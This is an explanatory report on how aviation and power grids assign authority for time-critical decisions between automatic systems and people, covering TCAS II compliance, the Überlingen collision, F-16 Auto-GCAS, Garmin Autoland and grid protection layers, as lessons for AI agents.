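# When AI should act without waiting for a human: lessons from aviation and power grids

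## How fast must pilots, grid operators and their machines decide?

A time-critical decision is one that becomes useless or harmful if it comes after a short deadline. Aviation and electricity supply face such decisions every day, and for decades both industries have left some of them to automatic protection, which is equipment or software that takes a preset emergency action without asking a person. For example, a device in a substation cuts off a damaged power line before anyone in the control room knows that something has happened. Both industries leave other emergencies to people. In each case, somebody had to decide in advance who or what would have authority, meaning the right to act without further permission. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice when they build systems that act rather than advise.

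A machine can usually act in time, but it may act wrongly because a sensor has failed or its designers never considered the situation. A person may understand the situation better but respond too late. Which risk matters more depends first on the time available, which ranges from thousandths of a second to many hours.

### From milliseconds to hours

| Task | Time scale | Who or what decides at the time | What people do beforehand |
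|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a faulty power line | Milliseconds | A protective relay | Engineers calculate and test the relay's settings |
| Holding the grid's frequency | Seconds | Automatic controllers, mostly at power stations | Engineers tune the controllers; operators keep generating capacity in reserve |
| Avoiding a mid-air collision | Tens of seconds | Software picks the manoeuvre; a pilot, or in some aircraft the autopilot, flies it | Engineers set the alarm thresholds; airlines train crews to respond |
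| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Control-room operators | Planners study likely failures and write procedures |
| Restoring supply after a blackout | Hours | Operators and field crews | Operators write restoration plans and rehearse them |

For the two fastest responses, engineers have in effect made the decisions years before the event, by choosing the thresholds that trigger them. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, when the readings match a fault, orders a circuit breaker to open before any operator could notice the fault. The response to falling frequency is slightly slower. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and automatic controllers start to raise output within seconds. If that fails, other relays begin load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid.

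Pilots may have less than a minute to avoid a collision with another aircraft. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft. When one comes too close, the system gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. According to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach and tells the crew to look for the other aircraft. The resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The shorter times apply near the ground. Above 20,000 feet the advisory comes at 35 seconds, when two aircraft closing at 900 knots are still almost nine nautical miles apart.

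The pilot gets five seconds of that time to begin the manoeuvre, or two and a half if the system later strengthens or reverses its instruction. According to the FAA's 2011 booklet on TCAS II, the software compares a climb with a descent on the assumption that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then reaches 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, each further second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet. When the advisory comes with only 15 seconds left, the pilot's reaction alone may take up a third of the time. Five seconds is long enough to recognise a rehearsed signal and move the controls, but not to discuss the matter with an air traffic controller.

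Operators in control rooms have minutes to decide, and they do weigh alternatives. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a paper by Mussi, Metelli and other researchers and infrastructure operators, describes how grid engineers handle an overloaded line today. The engineers can reroute power by switching lines, change the output of power stations, limit consumption or draw on batteries. They look for a remedy by hand, relying on experience, and test it in a simulation before using it. Rules set in advance name the lead operator, so nobody has to decide this during the emergency.

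The same paper gives a useful way to measure how long the engineers can think. Every action has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect (its lead time). Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that an overheating line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes. If a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator must choose that remedy within five minutes. With a battery that responds in one minute, the operator has 19 minutes to decide. The time available for human judgment therefore depends on the remedy as well as the emergency, and an organisation can give its operators more time to think by buying faster equipment.

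The overload example also shows that if people miss a decision they had minutes to make, the next one can come too fast for anything but a machine. A hot line expands, and if the operators don't decide in time, it disconnects automatically. Its current then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, leaving less time to respond.

Decision times vary similarly in railways and air traffic management. Mussi and colleagues report that railway staff may have to decide within minutes after an accident or a technical failure, but can have up to a few hours to decide how to reroute trains around an obstruction. Air traffic planning starts years before a flight and continues through the final days and hours to live control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). People have final responsibility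 for safety at every stage, but only the early stages give them ample time to review a computer's recommendations, such as when planners balance traffic up to seven days ahead.

Preparation matters however quickly a decision must be made, and high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, are unusually good at it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued, however, that sufficiently complex systems cannot avoid catastrophe for ever. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists five traits that researchers drew from nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to accept simple explanations, constant attention to current operations, practice in handling surprises, and a structure loose enough that anyone can raise an alarm and halt work.

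### In the loop and on the loop

A machine with a "human in the loop" does not act until a person approves, while a machine with a "human on the loop" acts without waiting for approval, but a person can watch, stop or reverse the action.

The two arrangements differ most in what happens when nobody answers, which designers call the default on silence. If the supervisor is distracted or overloaded, a machine that must wait for approval does nothing, which is dangerous when the emergency gets worse by the second. A machine that may go ahead acts anyway, and the danger then is a wrong action that nobody can undo.

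The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" lose some of their meaning when deadlines are short. A relay acts within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve or stop it. An operator can only reconnect the line afterwards, which helps if the disconnection was a mistake and did no lasting damage. A person is usefully on the loop only if the action is slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to reverse.

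Aircraft differ in how they carry out a collision-avoidance advisory, which allows a direct comparison of manual and automatic responses. In most cockpits the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. This resembles a human in the loop, since nothing happens until a person moves the controls, but the FAA does not want the crew to treat the advisory as a request for approval. It advises an "instinctive, immediate reaction", with narrow exceptions, such as when the manoeuvre would endanger the flight. Where the autopilot can respond automatically, the crew is on the loop, which means the pilots watch and, if the autopilot does not follow the advisory, disconnect it and fly by hand. The autopilot may accelerate the aircraft more gently than a pilot would, but it may also start the manoeuvre sooner.

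*Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), a critique of how people in aviation talk about automation, examines a different set of categories, which the FAA proposed for future urban aircraft. A human "within" the loop is always in direct control, which is more than approving what a machine proposes. A human "on" the loop supervises actively and can take full control. A human "over" the loop watches passively until the automation asks for help. Kaliardos finds that these categories overlap on an ordinary flight today, because pilots engage the autopilot, take over when they want to, and respond to alarms that tell them what to do. A contract or safety rule that requires "a human on the loop" is therefore vague unless it also specifies what the person can see, what they can stop, and by when.

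### Four functions

A more precise description starts from the task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Their model splits a task into four functions:

1. gathering information,
2. analysing it,
3. choosing an action,
4. carrying the action out.

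Designers can automate each function separately and to a different degree.

When a driver in an old vehicle approaches a stationary car, the driver must see it, judge the distance and speed, decide to brake and press the pedal. A display that shows the distance ahead automates the first of these four functions. A tone that warns of an imminent collision also automates the second, because the computer works out how soon the two cars will meet. If the display reads "brake", the computer has also chosen the action, although the driver can still swerve instead. Automatic emergency braking performs all four functions. Each step saves time but removes a chance for the driver to notice a mistake, such as the sensor confusing a metal sign with a car.

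In these terms, TCAS II automates the first three functions and usually leaves the fourth to the pilot. Grid engineers have plenty of automation for gathering information and some simulations for analysing it, but they choose the remedy themselves. Neither arrangement fits on a single scale from manual to automatic. Kaliardos makes this point with the six levels of driving automation. He combines a coarse list of driving functions with normal and fallback operation, the check on driving conditions, and the difference between deciding and acting, and gets 24 states that the six levels have to cover. He adds that when the FAA approves an aircraft design, its specialists examine possibly hundreds of functions in detail, including the assumptions behind each one about the people who operate it, and do not use such levels.

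The four functions have critics too. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they write of a frustrating gap between the predictions and real life. Teamwork and trust also affect the result, but the four functions include neither. Parasuraman and his co-authors themselves warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. The model is a good checklist of which jobs a machine has taken over, but a poor guide to how well the remaining people will perform.

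### Fixed rules, learned systems and AI agents

So far, "the machine" has meant anything that performs a function without a person. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the FAA's design standard, gives a similarly broad definition of automation, in which a device or system independently does what a human used to do. Both definitions cover relays and language models, so this report needs narrower categories.

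Fixed-rule automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as a relay opening a breaker if the current exceeds a set value for a set time. TCAS II is far more complicated but is also fixed-rule automation, since its designers specified the thresholds and the logic that selects a manoeuvre. A newer design, ACAS Xa, fits the category less neatly. It accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what its pilot will do, and it relies partly on a large table of values. It still qualifies because computers calculated that table before the flight and the system does not learn in the air.

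A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. An engineer chooses the data and the training method, but nobody writes down what the finished program should do for each input. Kaliardos says developers need to understand a task well enough to write the rules, or have enough data to train the program. Neither is enough to establish whether the result will cope with rare events, especially ones nobody has thought of, so he recommends trusting specific tests and demonstrations over general claims about what automation can do.

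An AI agent is a learned system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as other programs. A learned system that only forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand stops at the second of the four functions. An agent in a control room might read the alarms, run a simulation, pick a remedy and send the command to a switch, which covers all four. It might also combine its tools in a sequence that no engineer foresaw. An agent's possible mistakes are limited only by what its tools can do, whereas a relay can do little wrong beyond opening its breaker at the wrong moment or failing to open it.

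Almost all the historical evidence from aviation and power grids concerns fixed-rule automation, mainly because that was the technology available. The first standard version of TCAS II entered regular airline service in 1990, and the FAA based its confidence on millions of simulated encounters and years of flight trials with logic that changed only when engineers issued a new version. Learned systems have had little chance to build a comparable record. Mussi and colleagues note that grid engineers still have few automated assistants of any kind, and that supervisors alone still decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace.

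The evidence about people and deadlines should apply to AI fairly well. Five seconds is a short time for a pilot whether fixed rules or a trained network produced the instruction, and the latest time to decide depends on the equipment that carries out a command, whatever issued it. The machines' safety record is much weaker evidence about AI. After a relay opens a breaker by mistake, an engineer can usually trace the error to a setting or a broken part, correct it and check every other relay of the same type. A learned system may have no such setting, and retraining it to remove one error can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle correctly.

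## Who acts when an aircraft is seconds from a collision?

Airliners and fighter jets both carry equipment that prevents collisions seconds before impact, but it has different authority in each. On an airliner, TCAS II selects an escape manoeuvre and, in most cockpits, a pilot flies it. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, a computer takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up, although the pilot can override it. Designers have to allow for slow or mistaken pilots if the system only gives instructions, and have to worry more about it taking control when nothing is wrong if it flies the aircraft itself.

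### How TCAS II chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS II works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply normally contains that aircraft's altitude. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

The computer estimates the time left by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. If two aircraft are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots, they have 10/960 of an hour, or 37.5 seconds. Time is a better trigger than distance because 10 miles is an emergency for two jets flying head-on but not for two aircraft on nearly parallel courses.

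Dividing distance by closing speed fails when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft one nautical mile apart and closing at 60 knots would meet in 60 seconds by this calculation, but they could meet much sooner if one of them turns. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance. For a resolution advisory, this is 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles, depending on altitude, according to slides the FAA presented in 2024. The software checks height in a similar way, and it issues no advisory if it calculates that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally.

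When two aircraft at high altitude are closing at 960 knots, the first alert, a traffic advisory, sounds when they are 12.8 miles apart. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it, according to the FAA's slides. The resolution advisory follows 13 seconds later, at 9.3 miles. By then the software has chosen the direction that should give enough vertical separation. The target is 300 to 700 feet, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. Controllers usually keep airliners 1,000 feet apart vertically, so TCAS is meant to prevent a collision rather than restore normal spacing.

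If both aircraft carry the system, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one must reverse its instruction.

The calculation also assumes a standard pilot who takes the full five seconds to react. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, this pilot then accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of gravity, and manoeuvres harder if TCAS later reverses or strengthens the instruction. From level flight, it takes a little over three seconds at that acceleration to reach the usual 1,500 feet per minute, so even a pilot who responds exactly as assumed needs about eight seconds in total to reach that vertical speed.

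### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, many of them Russian schoolchildren, was crossing southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was approaching the same point near the town of Überlingen at the same height. The responsible controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and the visual conflict warning on his radar. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

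The controller noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's pilots followed theirs. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the captain had the controller's order to descend, which the controller soon repeated. Both aircraft descended and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

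Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have passed below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level, or above it if the Tupolev had climbed. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller couldn't see this because his screen did not show TCAS advisories. The 757's crew reported their descent by radio, but only about 13 seconds before the impact, when he was busy with another flight. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, still warns pilots that controllers don't know which advisories TCAS is giving the crew.

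The Tupolev's crew does not deserve all the blame for choosing the wrong instruction. German investigators found that the international rules and the operating manuals gave pilots incomplete and partly contradictory guidance. There had also been a warning seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb.

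In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, established that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, the crew must also tell the controller about any advisory that takes them away from their clearance, then return to their assigned altitude once the conflict is over. In the meantime, the controller gives that aircraft no instructions to manoeuvre.

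The priority rule gives TCAS authority over a controller for less than a minute, with good reason. TCAS recalculates every second and coordinates with the other aircraft's computer, while a controller works from radar data that may be several seconds old and has to direct two crews by voice. Any fixed order of priority would have removed the ambiguity at Überlingen, but ranking the controller first would have made TCAS useless whenever a controller made the original mistake.

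Engineers also had to correct the software. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1*, monitoring of the previous version exposed two problems. The logic for reversing an advisory performed poorly, which matters most when one aircraft moves the wrong way. In many cases, pilots also misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and climbed or descended faster instead of more slowly. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic and replaced the instruction with "level off, level off".

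### How often pilots follow the advisory

The priority rule helps only if pilots obey it. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, used radar recordings to find out how often they do. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes the first results, which cover 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground, so the analysts could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. They found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so many pilots will go years without seeing one outside a simulator.

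*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) provides the fuller analysis of how pilots respond to resolution advisories (RAs). It covers 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and the analysts could assess 1,032 of them. They checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory and, if the advisory was still in force, again at 12 seconds. By their original method, pilots had followed only 38% of the advisories at eight seconds. In 24% of cases the response was too weak or absent, and in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction.

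Other experts objected that this method was unfair to pilots who had to change direction. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS calls for a climb. The standard pilot reacts after five seconds and can change the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute in the next three. At the eight-second check, the aircraft is still descending at about 550 feet per minute, even though the pilot responded correctly. The original method used only the speed reached, so it could count this response as opposite. A revised method accounted for the initial vertical speed, the reaction time and the expected acceleration.

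| Response | Original method, 8 s | Original method, 12 s | Revised method, 8 s | Revised method, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Included above | Included above | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The revised method counted almost no pilots as flying the wrong way. This casts doubt on the widely repeated claim that a third of pilots do the opposite of what TCAS orders, and Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that the original method overcounted such cases. IATA has since adopted the revised method and planned to add it in 2025 to the system participating airlines use to monitor their crews. By either method, however, pilots fail to fly nearly half of all advisories correctly, even after 12 seconds.

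The improvement from 38% to 55% in the original method came almost entirely from advisories to level off, which made up about two thirds of the total. Compliance with these rose from 43% at eight seconds to 63% at 12 seconds, while compliance with instructions to climb or descend rose only from 24% to 26%. Under the revised method, too, crews flew no more than about a third of climbs and descents correctly. Of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when TCAS called for a climb or descent, 24 showed no measurable response after eight seconds. An aircraft in level flight has no vertical momentum to overcome, so the measurement problem cannot explain these cases.

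When the first instruction isn't working, TCAS may strengthen or reverse it. By the original method, pilots responded incorrectly to more than half of these changed instructions. There were only about 30, but a prompt response matters most in these cases.

The study cannot establish how much danger all this caused. Most conflicts would not have ended in a collision, and the other aircraft's movements also affected the distance between the two. In the close encounters the analysts examined, aircraft that followed an instruction to descend passed the other aircraft with an average of 407 feet of vertical separation, compared with 60 feet for those that went the opposite way. But these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. Radar also records vertical speed less accurately than onboard instruments, and airlines rarely share their recordings.

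### Why pilots hesitate

The radar analysts did not investigate pilots' reasons, but EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a poster summarising the results, reports that pilots did not follow 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The survey figure is much lower than the radar figures, perhaps because pilots count a late or weak response as following the advisory, or because they forget some mistakes.

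Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to ignore TCAS, because pilots struggle to judge whether a distant aircraft is slightly higher or lower, and they may be looking at the wrong one. Sightings also can't explain every failure to follow TCAS. Pilots see other aircraft more easily at low altitude, where traffic is slower and closer, but Michalski and Drozdowski found that compliance was also poor at high altitude.

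Unneeded advisories are a more likely explanation for slow responses to level-off instructions. TCAS often issues one when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned height and another is flying 1,000 feet above that height. The software detects that the two aircraft are converging but does not account for the first one being about to level off. To the crew, this is a nuisance activation, an automatic warning or action that was not needed. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often don't respond until they reach the assigned height. Such pilots are usually right about the traffic, but the habit is dangerous when the other aircraft is not where they expect.

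Simulators can show more than radar about what the crew knew and intended. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a series of experiments in which airline pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction. The simulator had a complete version of TCAS, and the researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgment to resolve conflicts with other traffic. This is closer to a real flight than a training session in which the instructor announces a TCAS exercise, because the pilot has to weigh the advisory against the controller's plan and whatever is visible outside. The survey poster recommends similar training, with realistic scenarios and no advance warning.

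### Designing around the pilot

Better training is one remedy. Another is to reduce the number of needless advisories and automate the response to the rest. Airbus offers a function for each purpose. TCAP makes the autopilot approach its assigned height more gently when there is traffic nearby, so TCAS is less likely to predict a conflict. AP/FD TCAS connects the advisory to the autopilot, which then flies the manoeuvre. If the pilot is flying by hand, AP/FD TCAS shows on the main flight display how far to raise or lower the nose.

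An autopilot responds without the delay that surprise or the wish for a second opinion can cause in a pilot. It will also follow a wrong advisory, so the crew still has to watch it. Airbus had the advantage of connecting two systems that were already in service. The software that chose the manoeuvre had been in use for many years, and the autopilot already controlled the aircraft's vertical speed on most flights.

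ACAS X, the family of systems intended to succeed TCAS II, drops the assumption that every pilot reacts after exactly five seconds. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method, which treats collision avoidance as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Their model describes an encounter with a few variables, such as the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft meet and the current advisory. It then assigns probabilities to what might happen in the next second.

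Each outcome has a cost. A near-collision costs a great deal, while an alert costs a little, and a reversal costs somewhat more than an ordinary alert. The computer looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost, using the following relation:

**Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)**

Here *s* is the current situation and *a* is a possible action, such as a climb advisory or no advisory. C is the immediate cost of that action. P is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′* one second later, and the last term is the cost of the best action available then. Engineers solve the equation by starting from the moment when the aircraft meet and working back in time. The results go into the large table that the aircraft carries. In flight, the system estimates the current situation from its sensors, looks up the costs, averages them over the situations the aircraft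 might be in, and selects the action with the lowest average cost.

An invented example shows how this limits needless alerts. Suppose engineers set a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 for staying silent and 0.011 for alerting, so the system waits. A few seconds later, the risks may have risen to 4% and 0.5%. The expected penalty is now 0.04 without an alert and 0.015 with one, so the system issues the advisory. By setting the penalties, engineers decide how much collision risk to accept to avoid disturbing crews unnecessarily.

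The calculation uses probabilities to account for how quickly the pilot responds. In an early version of the research, the modelled pilot had a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. About 40% of such pilots would still not have responded after five seconds. The table is therefore weighted towards advisories that leave some time for a late response. But better mathematics can only partly compensate for unreliable pilots. If the designers assume slower responses, the system has to alert earlier, when a collision is less certain, and this produces more of the needless advisories that teach crews to wait.

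Londner and Moss point out in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the simulations engineers use to test collision avoidance systems usually give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter. Real pilots' responses vary with height, vertical speed and the type of advisory, so a simulation that uses the average may underestimate the risk in the encounters where pilots are least likely to respond. Their model instead uses tens of thousands of American radar recordings to calculate the probability of a response from the circumstances of each encounter.

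ACAS X has moved beyond research. EUROCONTROL's guide to collision avoidance lists ACAS Xa and Xo, along with TCAS II version 7.1, as the only systems that meet the European mandate. Researchers have also experimented with replacing the table with neural networks, which raises separate problems of proof.

### Auto-GCAS takes the controls

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is designed to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The pilot may lose track of the aircraft's height while concentrating on a target, or pass out in a hard turn. The US Air Force attributes about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. It began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014, after decades of research with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer.

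Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help if the pilot is unconscious. A warning also has to come early enough for the pilot to react. An aircraft diving at 600 knots covers about 1,000 feet per second, so it would travel almost a mile in the five seconds a pilot might need. Fighter pilots deliberately fly fast and low, so a warning with that much margin would sound constantly during normal training. A computer that reacts almost immediately can wait much longer before acting.

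Auto-GCAS works in a continuous cycle:

1. It finds the aircraft's position and compares it with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, by rolling upright and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity.
3. It checks whether that path clears the terrain with a safety margin.
4. When the predicted path is about to touch the margin, it takes control and flies the recovery.

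The computer therefore intervenes at the last moment when a recovery is still possible. Before then, two arrow-like symbols move towards each other on the pilot's display, so an alert pilot can see the intervention coming and pull up first. The pilot can also stop the recovery with a switch on the control stick. If the pilot does nothing, the recovery continues, which saves the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious.

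The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's flying, and prevent collisions. The first means, for example, that the system must not act on unreliable data or put the aircraft into a manoeuvre it cannot safely complete. Boeing's MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down based on data from one faulty sensor, would have failed this requirement.

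The system ranks preventing crashes last, even though it was built to prevent them, because a sudden pull-up can itself be dangerous. It might send the aircraft towards another in the formation or expose it to enemy fire. Needless interventions would also lead pilots to switch the system off. In an invented example, a cautious design would prevent 90 of every 100 crashes and a more sensitive one 95. If the extra false alarms led a third of pilots to switch off the sensitive version, it would prevent only about 63. For these reasons, the designers accepted that their system would miss some crashes it might have prevented.

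By late 2016 the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving four aircraft and their pilots, and by mid-2019 the count had reached seven aircraft and eight pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn and his aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up before the student could respond. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is much easier when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive than when he might have pulled up a moment later.

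Joseph Lyons and other researchers reported in 2016 that test pilots' trust in the system depended on a lack of nuisance activations, a recovery that resembled what a pilot would do, and seeing the system work reliably in demonstrations and training. The late trigger helped limit nuisance activations. Pilots have little reason to resent a computer that takes over only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

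Avoiding another aircraft involves more uncertainty than avoiding the ground, so the F-16 alone does not justify letting TCAS take control of every airliner. The ground does not move, and a climb away from it rarely creates a new danger. In crowded airspace, a climb away from one aircraft may lead towards a third, and the escape also depends on what the other crew does. TCAS must also issue its advisory many seconds ahead, when a collision is much less certain than when the F-16's system acts. Airbus's automatic response shows that a machine can fly the manoeuvre on an airliner too, but it cannot remove that uncertainty.

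### A first emergency landing without a pilot flying

Autoland, a system made by the American flight equipment company Garmin, can control an aircraft for the rest of a flight rather than only for a manoeuvre of a few seconds. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. Garmin designed it mainly for small aircraft whose only pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself.

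Autoland was first used in an actual emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984. A workshop had installed the system that February, according to King Air Magazine. The aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, where a person without extra oxygen may be able to think clearly for only minutes. Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

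The King Air B200 that landed itself with Garmin Autoland carried two pilots and no passengers. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reported that both pilots were conscious and that, after some initial confusion, they decided to monitor the system rather than disengage it, because the flying conditions were complex. Early reports could have given the impression that neither pilot was able to fly. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), for example, quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the emergency system "was activated". Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quoted the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment", while Garmin confirmed the landing but put off giving details.

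Autoland could not safely wait for the crew before starting, because a loss of cabin pressure might have left both pilots unconscious. Once it was flying the aircraft, the pilots had time to consider their situation and could have disconnected it, but they let it handle the approach and landing while they kept watch.

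## How does a power grid protect itself before an operator can react?

Grid operators can have far less time to react than the King Air's pilots did. When a large power station fails, operators may have less than two seconds before the grid must start disconnecting customers. Several kinds of automatic protection act before anyone has read the first alarm.

### What frequency measures

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so at every moment generators must produce as much power as customers use, plus what the wires lose as heat. In most power stations a heavy turbine spins a generator, and all these machines turn in step. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the spinning machines make up the difference from their own energy of motion and slow down.

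Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, and it shows how fast the generators are turning. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in most of North America. Because frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, a device in any substation can detect a power shortage hundreds of miles away without receiving a message. A large fall in frequency can make turbine blades vibrate and crack. Power stations disconnect themselves to avoid this, at about 47.5 Hz in much of Europe, and each disconnection makes the shortage worse.

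A short formula gives the speed of the fall just after a power station fails:

**Initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2H)**

Here *f0* is the normal frequency and *ΔP* is the missing power as a fraction of the running generators' capacity. *H*, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the spinning machines could supply their full output from their rotational energy alone. The 2 appears because this energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a machine that loses 2% of its energy slows by only about 1%.

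Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 10% of its generation and its inertia constant, *H*, is 4 seconds. The frequency starts falling at 50 × 0.10 / (2 × 4), or 0.625 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds if nothing responds. If *H* is only 2 seconds, it reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so *H* tends to fall as they replace conventional power stations.

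A loss of 10% is extreme for a large grid, though a small island can lose that much of its supply when one generator fails. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts (MW), which is about 1% of a demand of 300,000 MW. With *H* still at 4 seconds, a 1% loss would take 16 seconds to pull the frequency down to 49 Hz. Countries that connect their grids therefore gain time to respond as well as spare power.

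The formula describes only the first moments. It leaves out the extra power that other generators and batteries soon provide, and the drop in power use as many electric motors slow down. It also leaves out the loss of the failed power station's rotating mass, the effect of voltage changes on demand, and the differences in frequency between regions during the first seconds. Engineers use the formula to estimate how much time they have, and run detailed simulations to choose settings.

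### The layers of protection

| Layer | What it measures | What it does | Typical delay | Who chooses the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Current and voltage at one piece of equipment | Open the circuit breakers around a fault | Less than 0.1 seconds, or up to a second or more for backup | The equipment owner's protection engineers |
| Automatic frequency response | Frequency or turbine speed | Raises or lowers output in proportion to the change | Under a second for batteries; seconds for turbines | Power station owners, following the grid operator's rules |
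| Staged load shedding | Frequency at a substation | Disconnects a fixed block of customers at each threshold | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the threshold | Regional planners, under rules that regulators approve |
| Special protection schemes | The state of named lines, and often the power on them | Disconnect named generators or customers | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Transmission planners, after simulating the failure |
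| Operators | Alarms, displays and simulations | Choose among many actions | Minutes | The operators themselves, within written limits |

Special protection schemes often act before load shedding, because they respond to the original failure and don't wait for the frequency to fall.

A protective relay depends on other equipment, so even a working relay can fail to open the breaker if the station battery is flat. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. Its *MIDAS In-Depth Training* (2021) defines a protection system that includes the relays, the sensors, the communication links, the station's battery supply and the circuit that opens the breaker.

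Many relays on long lines estimate the distance to a fault by dividing voltage by current. The result, in ohms, is roughly proportional to the length of wire between the relay and the fault. On a line that measures 40 ohms from end to end, a relay calculates 230 ohms in normal operation, with 230,000 volts and 1,000 amps. A short circuit halfway along the line reduces this to about 20 ohms, and the relay trips the breaker.

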